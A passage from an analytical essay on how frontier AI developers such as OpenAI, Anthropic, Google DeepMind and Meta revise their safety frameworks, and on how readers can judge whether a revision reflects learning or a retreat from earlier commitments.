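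Rivals could also act as counterparties. OpenAI's November proposal for common limits on AI capabilities would give each developer a reason to object if another dropped out. Anews reports that OpenAI cited the competitive disadvantage of its own September pause as a reason for shared standards. But the ordinary renegotiation problem returns, because if all the developers find a limit inconvenient, they can agree to relax it without the consent of the people it protects. OpenAI already expects the limits to change as safeguards improve, so someone outside the industry would need to decide whether the safeguards had improved enough.

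### Telling learning from retreat

As long as developers can amend their frameworks alone, readers will have to judge the amendments for themselves. When a developer says it is responding to something unforeseen, readers can start by checking whether the earlier text addressed it. Anthropic's old threshold didn't address the case of faster research without faster progress. But Anthropic had already discussed the problem of less careful rivals in 2023 and refused to treat them as an excuse. A company can still have good reasons for changing its mind about something it foresaw, but it should then defend the amendment as a change of policy rather than claim the problem is new.

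Even when a surprise is real, the right response could be to loosen the rules or to tighten them. Anthropic closed the gap in its research threshold by choosing the option that left it with fewer duties. That may well have been right, since the threshold was about overall progress. But a company that is learning should sometimes find that its rules were too weak, so readers can check whether the new text also tightens anything. In its 2025 revision, OpenAI weakened 30 commitments and strengthened two, while Google DeepMind strengthened more than it weakened in version 3.1.

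Such counts don't measure how much each change matters. Meta strengthened 13 commitments and added 57 in its 2026 revision, but it also changed its response to a high-risk model from "do not release" to "deploy with mitigations". That one change could outweigh most of the others, although Meta stated it plainly in its changelog.

A developer's reason for revising a commitment should also account for the size of the change. Google DeepMind once illustrated its threshold for AI research with progress at twice the rate of 2020 to 2024. It later replaced the figure and dates with a substantial acceleration "from historical rates", and announced that it had sharpened its definitions. If the company had learned that doubling was the wrong level, it could have chosen another number, but it removed the number, which made the threshold harder for anyone else to apply.

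The timing of a revision is weaker evidence, but still useful. In May 2025, the month Anthropic first applied its level 3 security standard, it narrowed the standard so that its safeguards no longer had to stop sophisticated insiders. The earlier version had made an exception only for highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. Anthropic called the revision minor. A company may find mistakes in a rule just as it prepares to follow it, because staff then study the rule closely for the first time. But a demanding rule also starts to cost money at that point, so a late loosening needs a fuller explanation than an early one.

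Readers can judge all this more easily if the company keeps its old promises public. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* preserves the original wording and target date of each safety goal that the company has completed or meaningfully modified. For example, in February 2026 Anthropic set itself the goal of finding ways round its weapons safeguards at least as well as all the participants in its bug bounty programme combined. It reported in October that it had succeeded, nearly three months early, and readers can compare that claim with the original goal. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) also includes a section on recent changes to its policy.

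Finally, a developer that changes a commitment because it has learned something should be able to predict what the change will achieve. In its first year under the policy, Anthropic completed one set of evaluations three days late. It then lengthened the interval between evaluations to six months to avoid rushed testing. A sceptic could call this a retreat, since it relaxed a rule the company had just broken. But if rushing was the problem, the tests should have improved once staff had more time. Anthropic could have stated beforehand what improvement it expected, and promised to restore the shorter interval if it didn't come.
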